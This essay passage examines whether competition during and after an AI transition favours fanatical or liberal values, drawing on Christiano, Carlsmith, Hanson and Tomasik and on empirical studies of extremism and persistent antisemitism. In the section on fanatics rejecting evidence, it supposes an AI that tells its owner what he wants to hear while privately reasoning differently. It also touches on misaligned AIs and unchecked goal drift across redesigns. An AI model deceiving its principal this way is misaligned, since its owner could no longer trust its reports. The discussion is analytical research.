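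The whole number matters. Suppose five players each start with $2 and secretly pick red or blue, and then everyone in the larger group pays $1 to everyone in the smaller one. Two friends who agree to pick different colours always gain at least $1 between them, so they end up with at least half of the $10 total. Two of the other three players can do the same, but the fifth has nobody to pair with and loses the $2 that the two pairs gain. A comment on Taylor's post notes that coalitions just short of two thirds sometimes can't get more than half the prize.

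Taylor's more practical doubt is that to copy a strategy, you have to know what it is and adapt it to your own circumstances. A rival's plan to mine the lithium under its hills doesn't help a country without lithium, unless the more general plan "use whatever your hills contain" works equally well for both. Taylor thinks it isn't obvious how to adapt a strategy this way and leaves the question open.

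Copying also works better for majorities. One winning strategy is to do business mainly with people who share your values. This works well for a group that makes up 60 per cent of a town, but a group that makes up 1 per cent would have too few customers. Christiano therefore says that a majority can copy such strategies from a minority, but a minority can't copy them from a majority. This puts small movements at a disadvantage whether they are fanatical or humane.

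### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Most come down to a few causes.

Some goals are easier than others to give to a powerful agent. Suppose engineers can build an AI system that maximises clicks, which a computer can count, but can't build one that makes its users wiser. Someone who wants clicks can then do well by building the most capable AI possible, a strategy that someone who wants wisdom can't copy. Christiano considers this failure of alignment the most important of the eleven. Large organisations may have a milder version of the problem if they are better at pursuing quarterly figures than subtler goals. Christiano worries less about this version because most of a company's influence still goes to its staff and shareholders as pay and dividends.

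Simple goals also make alliances easier. Two AI systems might merge their goals into one formula and share everything, while 99 groups of humans with vaguer goals argue over who controls the profits. Christiano thinks humans could cope, for instance by holding a lottery for control and bargaining before the draw about what the winner should do.

Threats are harder to deal with because Taylor's proof assumes that the prize is fixed, but in reality somebody may be able to destroy it. If 1 per cent of agents threaten to wreck the world unless they get half of it, the other 99 per cent cannot copy them. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is but can imagine it being a big deal. A comment on Carlsmith's talk raises the extreme possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process in which empty space would collapse into a different state and the collapse would spread, destroying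 everything in its path. If anyone could trigger it, an agent with very few resources could extort all the others.

People who care little whether the world survives can also take profitable risks that others won't. Christiano thinks this matters less, since it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, though he says a new technology could change this.

Human bodies are a weakness too. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can release a plague, and people who want their children to live have to spend resources on stopping it. But the AI needs power stations and chip factories, which may be just as vulnerable. An AI that serves "whatever Paul wants" has another weakness, because an enemy can persuade Paul to want something else without harming him. Paul could protect himself by seeing almost nobody, but few people would accept living that way.

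Persuasion can favour some values even when nobody has a powerful AI. Christiano suggests that people might be easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values. Holders of the simple ideology could then grow in number by preaching, and others couldn't copy them. In the simple model, a difference in conversion rates would have the same effect as a difference in growth rates.

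Ordinary generational change has the same effect. A sixteenth-century nobleman with specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make his great-grandchildren share them. Christiano calls this the most obvious way copying has failed in the past. It worries him much less than alignment does, partly because he thinks later generations may know better, and partly because machines may soon make most decisions, which would make handing control to a new generation optional.

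Finally, people spend resources on things they want now. If alien AIs hold 1 per cent of resources and devote everything to long-run influence, while humans devote a tenth of theirs, the AIs' share of long-run influence comes to about 9 per cent instead of 1. Christiano thinks people would lose influence this way only once, since the resources they set aside for the long term could keep pace afterwards, and a majority could win some of it back by taxing savers. Hanson is less optimistic in *On Evolved Values*, where he argues that people may choose to pursue their present values with their present resources, but must accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining share of future behaviour.

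Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't true but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it could fail. In the comments on his essay, Wei Dai raises the more general problem that humans make mistakes and miss complicated strategies, and an AI that defers to its user's wishes will inherit some of those mistakes. It may see a rival using a clever plan and still be unable to copy it, because its user would not understand or approve. If people would care far more about the distant future after thinking it over, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what they would have wanted.

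Dai's objection seems right, and the assumption fails in many cases for something meant as a default. It is more useful as a benchmark, because we can use it to identify where competition could remove a value only if that value had some particular disadvantage. Christiano himself doesn't expect a large human coalition to rely on copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something terrible.

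### A race that everyone would rather stop

In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes wasteful competition, such as an arms race, from competition that favours bad values even when it wastes nothing. Agreements could end the waste, because all sides would gain.

Another of his examples of waste is a race to settle the universe, taken from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In Hanson's model, ships land at "oases", such as stars, where they grow colonies that launch more ships. Whoever arrives first owns the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star that ships are approaching at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists' values vary or mutate, and each colony makes its own decisions.

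Hanson then argues that the colonists at the very front must be those who put the most into speed, whatever their ancestors hoped to do with the stars. Suppose the ships from each front-line star founded more than one new colony on average. Some colonists could then give up a little of that growth to travel slightly faster, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until no spare growth is left, when on average only one of the ships launched from each star survives to found another colony.

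Hanson's paper doesn't estimate what fraction of the universe's resources such a race would waste, and its title suggests more waste than its model proves. An invented example shows how the waste could arise. Two powers each own half a galaxy, and they will divide a second, empty galaxy in proportion to how much each burns on ships. Each wants to have as much as possible left to use at the end. If neither trusts the other, each does best by burning half of what it owns, or a quarter of a galaxy. They then split the new galaxy evenly and end up with three quarters of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to split it evenly without a race, each would have had a whole galaxy.

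This kind of race doesn't select between the two powers' values, because both use up the same amount of resources and each keeps half of what is left. Their descendants inherit fewer resources but hold the same mix of values. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology for making commitments will help prevent such waste.

### Values with a built-in edge

Locust-like values are a harder problem. Carlsmith imagines agents who want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips would object to this, because it would want to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

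If locusts are one of the powers in the two-galaxy example, they burn everything they own, half a galaxy, on ships. The other power's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the new galaxy. It ends with 0.59 of a galaxy and the locusts end with 0.71. The locusts' share has risen from half of all resources to about 55 per cent of what remains for the next race.

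The other power could match the locusts by burning everything too. It would then have half the new galaxy and nothing else, for a total of 0.5, which is worse by its own standards than the 0.59. It can copy the strategy, but doing so defeats its purpose in wanting the galaxy. It also can't bargain with the locusts by offering to share the savings, because locusts don't want savings. A power that only wanted the most territory in the end might still accept a bargain.

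The edge matters more when it can compound over more generations. *Space races* points out that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, which gives selection many generations to act on. If ships can cross very long distances in a single flight, settlement takes only a few generations, and competition has much less chance to change the settlers. The expansion of the universe also puts most distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has to end. Settlers with other aims could burn resources as eagerly as locusts while there was still territory to win, then stop.

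Locusts would also gain less if settled territory were easy to defend, because they could not take what slower settlers already held. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence is this easy at about 80 per cent, and so the expected loss from leaving locusts alone at about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about war in space. Whether territory is easy to defend depends on physics that nobody has tested in battle. If attackers have the advantage, peaceful settlers will need arsenals to keep up with enemies who enjoy building them.

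Other values could give their holders an advantage. Carlsmith mentions agents willing to lie, steal, or use methods that cause a great deal of suffering, and agents who don't stop to think about whether what they are doing is wrong. He responds to the objection that liberal societies have done well without such methods by arguing that about a hundred years of evidence is a small sample of the political strategies that might exist.

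His remedy is to keep such agents from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. This could require limits on reproduction, settlement or weapons, and the power needed to enforce them also frightens him. He doesn't think a future of unrestricted competition would necessarily be worthless. Agents that build spaceships have to be intelligent, and if any sufficiently intelligent and self-aware mind is conscious, a locust world would contain a lot of consciousness. He is more doubtful that it would contain pleasure or kindness to the weak.

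### Whether values stay fixed along the way

The copying argument assumes that an altruist who spends a thousand years competing will still be an altruist at the end. Tomasik grants that far-sighted altruists might survive, but he expects them to remain a minority, because companies and governments can plan strategically too. Competition could also remove the feelings behind much of today's altruism, since they serve no competitive purpose.

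Christiano argued in 2013 that selection favours patience, so people who care about the distant future will gradually gain influence over those who don't. Tomasik doubts that this helps altruists much. Rich people who care mainly about themselves already invest in AI companies, and caring about events a million years from now doesn't obviously help anyone displace them. An egoist who expects to live for a billion years also has good reason to be patient.

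Tomasik's later essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* distinguishes changes in who holds power from changes in the values themselves. If one investor buys Google stock and another buys Pets.com, their fortunes diverge, but nobody could have known in advance which would gain, so each could expect to keep about the same share of wealth. War affects values less evenly, because people with similar values tend to live near each other and lose together, and because coalitions may deliberately form against one group. Still, a value with more power now has a better chance of having power later, provided it still exists.

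That reasoning fails if values mutate. Tomasik thinks AI might make them mutate faster, because programmers can edit a machine's goals much more easily than evolution can rewire a brain. A society of many interacting systems may have no single place where its goals are written down. Redesigning an AI system also risks altering its goals. If each redesign has a one in a thousand chance of doing so, the original goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand redesigns and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand.

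A competitor can reduce this risk by checking each new design, but checking takes time. Suppose two AI powers double their output with every redesign. A reckless power releases one every 12 months, and a careful power takes 13 because it spends a month on tests. The reckless power then has an advantage of about 5 per cent a year, enough to cut the careful power's share of their combined output from half to 1 per cent in about 86 years. Carlsmith lists this as a possible advantage, since agents who don't care what their successors want can skip the checks. What an agent wants would then continue to affect whether it wins.

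The delay caused by testing redesigns is the best reason to doubt that even patient and clever agents can copy a winning strategy. It applies mainly to redesigns, because a computer can check an exact copy against the original with very little work. If technology one day stops improving, there will be no better designs to rush out, and the careful power's delay will stop growing. The reckless power also risks losing its founders' values. After enough unchecked redesigns, it may share only their willingness to redesign, so a fanatic who cares about his doctrine has as much reason as a liberal to run the tests.

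The pressure to sacrifice fidelity for speed probably depends on how much unclaimed territory or undiscovered technology remains. While there is plenty, whoever moves first gains most, so speed is worth some loss of fidelity. Once rivals have claimed everything, a power gains little from being a month early and could lose a lot from a successor that turns against it. Inherited values are therefore in most danger during rapid growth, which many people expect from the AI transition.

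### Which values can get through

A value can survive competition unchanged if its holders can put off acting on it while they compete and can make their successors hold it too. As in the competition for wealth, aims that can wait do best. If designers can state such an aim precisely, they can copy it exactly and leave acting on it until last.

Values about how to live during the competition do worse. People who rest on the sabbath give up a seventh of the week, and if they work through it to keep up, they can't make up for a thousand years of missed sabbaths when the competition ends. The same goes for making decisions by public debate when a rival makes them in seconds. Competition can wear down such customs even if everybody would like to keep them, unless the competitors all agree to do so.

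AI may preserve some of these customs by doing the work. When machines run the factories, a woman who rests on Saturday costs her side only the expense of supporting her, which may shrink as a share of the economy. If keeping everyone comfortable took all of today's world output, it would take only 0.1 per cent of an economy a thousand times larger. But a rule that slows growth by 1 per cent a year leaves its followers further and further behind their rivals. Human comfort could therefore survive hard competition more easily than a ban on some profitable technology, although rivals could still threaten the humans themselves.

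Openness to changing one's mind is especially hard to preserve. Parents who want their descendants to reach their own conclusions can't write those conclusions into a machine today. They need flexible influence and people who keep arguing with each other for as long as it takes, which gives manipulators time to work on those people. A dogmatist can build his answer into his successors and stop listening to arguments. That could make fanatical values easier to preserve than liberal ones, even without any advantage fanatics get from their lack of moral restraint.

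## Whether fanaticism helps or hurts in competition

To last, fanatics must keep their doctrine unchanged and hold on to their resources while others try to outgrow or defeat them. Fanaticism could affect how well its holders compete, though the sceptic treats it as one more value that competition will make irrelevant. Certainty, hatred of an enemy and readiness to use any means are separate traits, and one may help a regime while another ruins it.

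### Rejected evidence, few allies and lost talent

Althaus and colleagues think fanatics will probably lose in the long run, partly because they reject evidence. Mao let ideology govern the Great Leap Forward, and one of the deadliest famines in history followed. The Nazis dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", which helps explain why Germany never built a nuclear weapon. ISIS, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, wasted resources on the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy named it the site of a final battle.

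Yet Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket, and Stalin's Soviet Union built an atomic bomb. Fanatical governments can keep ideology out of the fields that give them power, and they can steal what more open societies invent. A rocket engineer can believe whatever the party tells him about history and still do his calculations correctly.

This seems to work less well for decisions about war. Japan's leaders had to judge how Americans would respond to an attack, and Hitler had to judge how long the Soviet Union would hold out. Ideologies tend to include many claims about the character of enemies, so a fanatic is least likely to listen to his experts on these questions. AI could worsen the problem for a ruler who insists that his systems agree with him, because rivals will have systems built to find the truth. But Althaus and colleagues also suggest that such an AI might tell its owner what he wants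 to hear while privately reasoning from evidence, which would remove much of the handicap.

Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies. Communists see religious fundamentalists as reactionary, fundamentalists see communists as godless, and nationalists from different countries often fight each other. Hitler and Stalin did cooperate for almost two years, until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. A stronger counterexample is that Britain and the United States then allied with Stalin because they needed him, so his fanaticism did not keep him out of the winning coalition.

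Fanatical regimes also lose talent. Jewish scientists who fled the Nazis helped the Allies defeat them, and Russia has lost many skilled people since 2022. A regime can close its borders, as North Korea does, but it still can't attract scientists who would rather live elsewhere. This disadvantage could shrink a great deal if AI systems come to do most research, since a regime could buy or steal those systems and they would have no way to emigrate.

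### Few limits, credible threats and long plans

Fanatics can use methods that others refuse. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme, and Iran sent child soldiers into human-wave attacks in its war with Iraq. But it's hard to find a case where such methods decided anything important. The Iran-Iraq war ended in stalemate, and Althaus and colleagues concede that the lethal experiments of Nazi and Japanese doctors gave neither country a large advantage. They worry more that a future regime might use suffering to make its digital workers more productive.

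A fanatic's threats are also easier to believe. If a leader who hates the rest of the world threatens nuclear war, other governments have more reason to give way than if a friendly prime minister made the same threat. But his promises are harder to believe, and frightened neighbours have good reason to arm and join forces against him, even if his threats can win concessions at first.

Fanatical regimes often spend heavily on weapons too. On average, full democracies spend about 40 per cent less on their armed forces than authoritarian states, and North Korea probably spends around 25 per cent of its output on its military and nuclear programme. However, South Korea's economy is more than fifty times as large, so it could match that spending with half a per cent of its output. Heavy military spending helps a regime survive or win a short war, but it takes money from investment that would pay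 for weapons later.

Finally, fanatics may be more patient. Mao spent decades building his power, and a dictator can impose hardship for years without worrying about the next election. Since patient investors tend to gain wealth, this could be the most important advantage in a long peaceful competition. But there is little evidence that fanatics are more patient. Althaus and colleagues note that Mao and Hitler were often impatient in practice, and a leader who wants to see utopia before he dies has a reason to hurry.

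### Who is willing to die

The best argument that fanaticism helps in competition is probably that fanatics fight harder. At Kudilah, a village in northern Iraq, about 90 ISIS fighters held off several hundred opponents. More than half of the 90 died, including over a dozen suicide attackers. For *The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017), researchers interviewed 56 of those opponents in early 2016: 19 Peshmerga (soldiers of the Kurdish regional government), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen.

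The study measured two kinds of commitment. A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. Identity fusion is the feeling that oneself and one's group are inseparable. The men reported it by choosing among pictures of a small circle and a large one that overlapped to different degrees. For each sacred value, the researchers asked which of these things the man would do for it: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. The score was the number of acts he would accept, from 0 to 5.

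The Peshmerga averaged 2.56, the army Kurds 1.82 and the militiamen 1.70. When the researchers made the men choose between a sacred value and a group they were fused with, 59 per cent put at least one value above their own family. These men scored higher, as did men who had been wounded in battle. In a similar study of 545 people in Spain, more than 77 per cent chose family.

The men also used a slider on a tablet to resize a drawn body, once to show a group's physical strength and once to show its "spiritual" strength, meaning its conviction and courage. Men who thought their own side had more conviction than ISIS were more willing to make sacrifices. The perceived difference in physical strength did not reliably predict willingness. Together, the two differences accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in willingness among the fighters and 4 per cent in a Spanish sample of 311.

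This is good evidence that ordinary calculations of what a person stands to lose do not explain who fights, but it doesn't show that fanatics have a special advantage. These men were fighting against ISIS, and their sacred values were mostly a homeland, a language or the unity of Iraq. The researchers also ran 14 online studies in Spain, with 6,649 participants in all. In one, they reminded people of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and those who felt fused with Spain and held democracy sacred were the most willing to make sacrifices. The score for fighters also mixes self-sacrifice with cruelty, though a man can be ready to die for his village and still refuse to torture anyone.

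Tossell (2022), in *Spiritual over physical formidability*, found the same link between personal conviction and willingness to fight across 11 studies with 3,285 people in six countries. Among military cadets, the link was mediated by loyalty to their group, which any competent army tries to build.

In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) compares Britain and France in 1940. France, with a demoralised army and a discredited government, gave in. Britain was militarily weaker but fought on, which he attributes largely to a shared commitment to liberal values. When German armies approached Moscow the next year, the Soviet government apparently judged that it would fight better with less ideology. Stalin called on people to fight for Russia rather than for communism, suspended the power of party commissars to overrule commanders and halted the campaign against the Orthodox Church. He brought the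 commissars back once he was winning.

The Taliban are the strongest example of fanaticism helping. They outlasted an Afghan army with far better equipment, and American generals later blamed themselves for ignoring the will to fight. But Atran selects cases whose outcomes he already knows, so we can't use them to estimate how often devotion beats material strength. ISIS fighters were also highly devoted, yet the group had lost Mosul, its largest city, by the middle of 2017. During the Second World War, the United States also sent its allies supplies worth more than $50 billion at the time, most of which went to Britain and the Soviet Union.

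### Why strict groups keep committed members

Strict rules can make a group more devoted by putting off less committed people. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, treats a religion as a club whose members enjoy it more when the others take part wholeheartedly. Such a club has a problem with free riders, who enjoy the company and help but contribute little. Burdensome demands, such as wearing strange clothes or avoiding certain foods, can solve this problem even if every member is rational.

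In an invented example, half the members of a congregation give it ten hours a week and half give it two. Each member gets one unit of benefit for every hour that the average member gives, so everyone gets six. The leaders then require everyone to wear odd clothes. The embarrassment takes away three units from each devoted member, but it would take away eleven from each half-hearted member, who has more friends and customers outside to lose. The half-hearted leave, because even the best possible congregation would give them only ten units, less than they would lose by staying. The average rises to ten hours, and the devoted now get seven units after subtracting the embarrassment, one more than before the otherwise pointless rule.

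The same model covers communes, political parties and work groups. A party that makes its members say something outrageous in public may lose most of its supporters and keep the ones who will do anything for it. *Salience and congregational growth* uses a survey of American congregations from 2000 and finds that stricter ones were more likely to be growing, but only prohibitions on things that mattered within the group's own tradition made a difference. A survey taken once can't show whether strictness caused the growth.

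Strictness does not require hatred, as the pacifist Amish show. Strictness tends to keep a group small, because strict rules work by driving people away.

### Extremists in civil wars

In *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017), Barbara Walter uses similar reasoning to explain why Salafi jihadists, who want to create a caliphate by force, did so well after 2003. Most Muslims do not support that goal, yet by 2016 Salafi jihadist groups made up 70 per cent of the major militant groups in Syria, half of those in Somalia and 35 per cent of those in Iraq.

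An extreme ideology can help rebel leaders solve three problems. They need people to risk their lives for a victory that others will share, and a religious group can promise those people paradise, a reward its leaders don't have to supply. They need to know who will stay loyal when unsupervised, and demanding that recruits give up friends, family and pleasures puts off the uncommitted. They also need to convince civilians that they won't become corrupt once they win. A leader who lives under harsh rules himself is more believable than one who only makes speeches.

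Zealots are therefore useful early on, because they win battles and their victories attract moderates who want to be on the winning side. Many fighters left the Free Syrian Army, a more moderate rebel force, because ISIS looked better funded and better organised. Walter argues that neither the leaders nor most of their supporters need to believe the ideology. If she is right, the success of an extreme group is weak evidence of how many people hold extreme values.

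Walter expects extremism to help a group when many groups compete for the same supporters, when leaders and recruits know little about each other, and when no courts or other institutions restrain whoever wins. Shia and Kurdish groups in the same wars had fewer rivals among their own people and deeper local roots, and they radicalized much less. This comparison supports her theory, but it comes from the same few wars that inspired the theory, and she runs no statistical test. She acknowledges that wealthy Gulf donors and brutality may also have helped the jihadists.

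Extremism also has costs in her account, because it attracts American air strikes, makes a peace settlement harder and tends to split movements. Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaida's branch in Syria, broke with al-Qaida and changed its name partly to avoid those strikes. The successor group led the offensive that took Damascus in December 2024. This is one case, but it fits the idea that extremism helps a group get started and later makes it harder for the group to govern a country.

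Research of this kind easily becomes circular. In *Extremism and Terrorism*, Joyce and Fortna point out that people often call groups extremist because of their extreme acts, and then explain those acts by the extremism. Joyce and Fortna measure extremism by how far a group's goals are from the status quo, while Walter measures it by how far they are from majority opinion. Neither measure is the same as fanaticism, and abolitionists would once have counted as extremists on both.

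### Hostility to outsiders in a simulated world

An older explanation for hatred of outsiders is that it helped our ancestors win wars. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, tested whether this could work with a computer simulation of 20 groups of 26 members. Every member is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). Children inherit these traits, with rare mutations, and a quarter of members move to another group each generation.

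Altruism and hostility both leave the individual worse off. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but the whole group shares that benefit, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. A hostile member misses the gains from dealing with neighbours, which can reach 0.026 for a tolerant member. Selection within a group therefore favours people who are selfish and tolerant.

Each generation, the groups meet in pairs. If a meeting turns hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, who are the only people willing to fight. Suppose two groups of 26 people have 20 and 10 fighters. The chance of war is then 10/26, or 38 per cent. If war comes, the stronger group has a 69 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. Each fighter has a 14 per cent chance of dying. After a defeat this lopsided, about 96 per cent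 of the losers' survivors also die, and the winners' children take over the losers' land.

Every run described in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* begins with a population in which nobody is altruistic or hostile. Over the long run, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of people are parochial altruists and about a quarter of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds are parochial altruists, three quarters of meetings are hostile, and war kills 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation. Neither altruism nor hostility would have spread alone. Switches between the two states are rare but can happen within 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

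The same rules of competition support two very different moral cultures, which is awkward for the sceptic's view. The culture that prevails at a given time depends on history and luck. A population that starts peaceful tends to stay peaceful, because tolerant groups gain from dealing with each other.

It is doubtful how far this applies to modern politics. Parochial altruists do worse when groups are larger or when more people move between them, so we can learn little about a state of 100 million from a model with groups of 26. The model also assumes that tolerant people never fight, so it can't distinguish hatred of outsiders from willingness to defend one's home. Britain in 1940 suggests that people can be willing to defend their home without much hatred of outsiders. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and that teaching can easily redirect or override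 hostility to outsiders.

### When harming a rival pays

Spite, in the biological sense, is behavior that harms both the actor and someone else. Selection can favor it because selection acts on shares, and an actor can gain a larger share by losing less than its rivals do.

Suppose *n* powers each have resources of 1. One of them pays *c* to destroy an amount *d* of its rivals' resources. Its share was 1/*n*, and it becomes (1 − *c*)/(*n* − *c* − *d*). Rearranging shows that its share has grown only if

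$$d>(n-1)\,c$$

With two powers, the harm just has to exceed the cost. With a hundred, it has to be more than 99 times the cost.

If two powers have 100 units each and one spends 5 to destroy 15 of the other's, they end with 95 and 85, and the attacker's share rises from 50 to about 53 per cent. If there are ten powers, the same attack cuts the attacker's share from 10 per cent to about 9.7, while each of the eight bystanders rises to 10.2 without spending anything. Choi and Bowles mention an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which punishing someone cost the target three times what it cost the punisher. At that ratio, spite raises the punisher's share only if there are two or three competitors, and leaves it unchanged if there are four.

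A larger share is also worth having only in some situations. If the two powers had traded instead and gained 10 units each, they would both have 110. A government that wants to feed its people should prefer 110 to 95. A government that expects a war next year, in which the ratio of forces decides who survives, may prefer to have 95 while its rival has 85. If the victim retaliates equally hard, both powers fall to 80, and the share held by a third power that stayed out rises from 33 to 38 per cent of the total.

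Spite is therefore most likely to spread when a few powers compete for something fixed, attacks take few resources, and retaliation is weak. An AI transition that left three or four powers in control of most resources would meet the first condition. A power would then gain from destruction if each unit it spent destroyed more than two or three units of its rivals' resources.

Fanatics often aim their hatred at people under their own rule, and the formula gives them no advantage there. A regime that kills or expels its own engineers spends resources doing so and also loses their work. If the engineers escape to a rival, the rival gains as well, which is roughly what happened with Germany's Jewish scientists. Competition might favour hatred of a foreign rival, but it should work against persecution at home, unless persecution keeps a government in power that would otherwise fall.

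### How much fanaticism there is now

Fanatics begin the AI transition with little power. Althaus and colleagues name three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan under the Taliban. Together these states have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its output, while liberal democracies have roughly 75 per cent of output. The 0.5 per cent excludes larger states with some worrying tendencies, such as Russia, and fanatical movements in countries without fanatical governments.

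The estimate of 500 million to 1 billion individual fanatics covers four groups and adjusts for overlap between them. Althaus and colleagues put fanatical Muslims at about 400 million, based mainly on polls indicating that some 350 million people supported the death penalty for leaving Islam. They put fanatical Christians at 200 to 250 million, extremist ethno-nationalists at 50 to 400 million and radical communists at 5 to 50 million.

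These figures are uncertain. The Christian estimate relies partly on the 20 per cent of American adults who agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society. Many of them may mean something that involves no violence, so they would not count as fanatics. The estimate also extrapolates from a survey of African countries in 2008 and 2009. The range for ethno-nationalists is so wide because hardly anyone has asked the right questions. Telling a pollster that a killing would be justified is also very different from helping with it, although some people who would help won't admit it.

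The survey of 1,084 people on eternal punishment has the same weakness, as well as unrepresentative samples and inconsistent answers, but it does measure the wish for such punishment in several ways. By the strict count, 7 to 11 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 16 to 23 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, said they would themselves create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The figures for creating hell were similar. Agreement with creating hell correlated at only 0.25 with a measure of sadism, so most of the wish probably comes from something else, perhaps ideas about justice.

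Fanatics now account for 0.5 per cent of output. Even if they grew 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else, which nothing above suggests they do, they would need about 530 years to reach half. They can gain power much faster by converting people or seizing control of a state. Communists governed over a third of humanity at their peak, only decades after the Russian Revolution, and fewer than 25 years separated the founding of the Nazi party from the Holocaust. The present share is reassuring only as long as no fanatical movement captures one of the countries that lead in AI, by coup or by persuasion.

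### Which parts survive, and in whose hands

Devotion, loyalty and discipline seem to help groups compete, especially in wars between small groups, but liberal societies can have all of these. Certainty about facts hurts, though less than one might hope when a regime lets its engineers think freely. Readiness to use any means brings quick gains but then makes enemies. Together, these traits don't give fanatics a steady advantage. The fanatics most likely to do well over a long period are those who are certain only about matters that don't affect performance, such as who deserves to suffer.

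A small fanatical state may last without defeating its rivals if it controls its own people and deters invasion. Althaus and colleagues observe that protest at home has not brought down the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Foreign powers often prefer not to act. The United States entered the Second World War only after Japan attacked it, and respect for other countries' sovereignty, though usually good, also protects cruel governments.

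A small fanatical group without a state can also last in a tolerant society if it keeps enough of its children or recruits enough outsiders. It can do much less harm than a fanatical state, because it has no territory in which to impose its rules and the police can stop it from hurting people.

If a fanatical state survives, continued competition would do little to remove its cruelty. Suppose the state diverts a thousandth of its investment to punishing heretics and otherwise invests as its rivals do. By the time the rivals have expanded a millionfold, it would be only about 1.4 per cent smaller than they are.

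## How long political culture has lasted, and when it has not

A state can keep its territory and still lose its values, whether fanatical or tolerant, if its children stop believing in them. Economists have tried to measure how long such attitudes last by comparing towns and countries with the same places generations or centuries earlier. If attitudes usually fade within a lifetime, the political culture of the AI transition will matter little in the long run, even without competition, unless something new preserves it.

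### Hatred that outlived its targets

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns accused the Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, ask whether the same towns were more antisemitic than others almost 600 years later. Their main sample is 325 towns that had Jewish communities both before the plague and between the world wars, and for which clear evidence survives about what happened in 1348–50. Pogroms took place in 235 of them.

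| | Towns without a pogrom in 1348–50 | Towns with one |
|---|---|---|
| Violent attacks on Jews in the 1920s (% of towns) | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Vote for the antisemitic DVFP, May 1924 (%) | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Nazi vote, May 1928 (%) | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, 1935–38 (per 10,000 people) | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Attack on a synagogue in November 1938 (% of towns) | 79.1 | 93.8 |
| Jews deported after 1933 (per 100 living there in 1933) | 24.2 | 35.6 |

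All six differences are in the same direction. When Voigtländer and Voth combine the measures into one index, towns with a medieval pogrom score about 0.3 standard deviations higher, a modest gap compared with the ordinary variation among towns. The first row is based on 20 attacks, 19 of them in towns with a medieval pogrom. If those attacks had struck towns at random, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in 85. But 213 of the 232 pogrom towns in that comparison had no attack in the 1920s, so the medieval record is a poor predictor for any single town.

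To test whether the pogrom towns were just more right-wing, or lay in a harsher part of the country, Voigtländer and Voth compared each one with its two nearest neighbours that had no pogrom, typically about 20 miles away. The differences remained. Königheim and Wertheim, for example, are about six miles apart, but only Wertheim had a pogrom during the plague. In 1928 the Nazis won 8.1 per cent of the vote there and 1.6 per cent in Königheim.

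A split on the German right allows a more specific test. In 1922 the nationalist DNVP expelled several of its loudest antisemites, and the new DVFP offered a similar but more antisemitic programme. In 1924 the DNVP did 2.7 percentage points worse in towns with a medieval pogrom than in other towns, while the DVFP did about 1.5 points better. This suggests that the towns had inherited antisemitism in particular, though Voigtländer and Voth can't rule out that they had inherited a hatred of minorities in general.

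Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. As a result, many generations of townspeople hardly met a Jew. Passion plays and church sculptures may have kept the hatred going. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jews every year until 1968. Migration was also low, with newcomers making up only about 2 per cent of a typical town's population in each generation before 1820. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that more than half of the people in 1920 had a direct ancestor in the same place in 1350.

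The correlation between a medieval pogrom and an attack in the 1920s is 0.17. If each of the 19 generations in between kept the same share of the difference, that share was about 91 per cent, and the difference halved roughly every 220 years. Pogroms are a crude measure of what people felt, so the feeling itself may have faded more slowly.

### Where the hatred faded

Medieval pogroms did not predict later antisemitism in towns of the Hanseatic League, a network of northern trading cities. The link was also weaker in southern towns that were more open to trade, although those towns were no less antisemitic on average. The link disappeared in cities that grew much faster than average after 1750. Those cities grew through migration, since cities before 1850 were too unhealthy to grow through births.

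Voigtländer and Voth suggest that newcomers diluted the old attitudes, and that discrimination against outsiders cost trading cities too much. A merchant who refuses to deal with strangers loses business to one who doesn't. Rugged country and distance from a larger town made no reliable difference, although we might expect remote places to preserve old customs. These findings are less secure than the main one because only 36 towns in the main sample belonged to the League, and the growth data cover only 110 towns.

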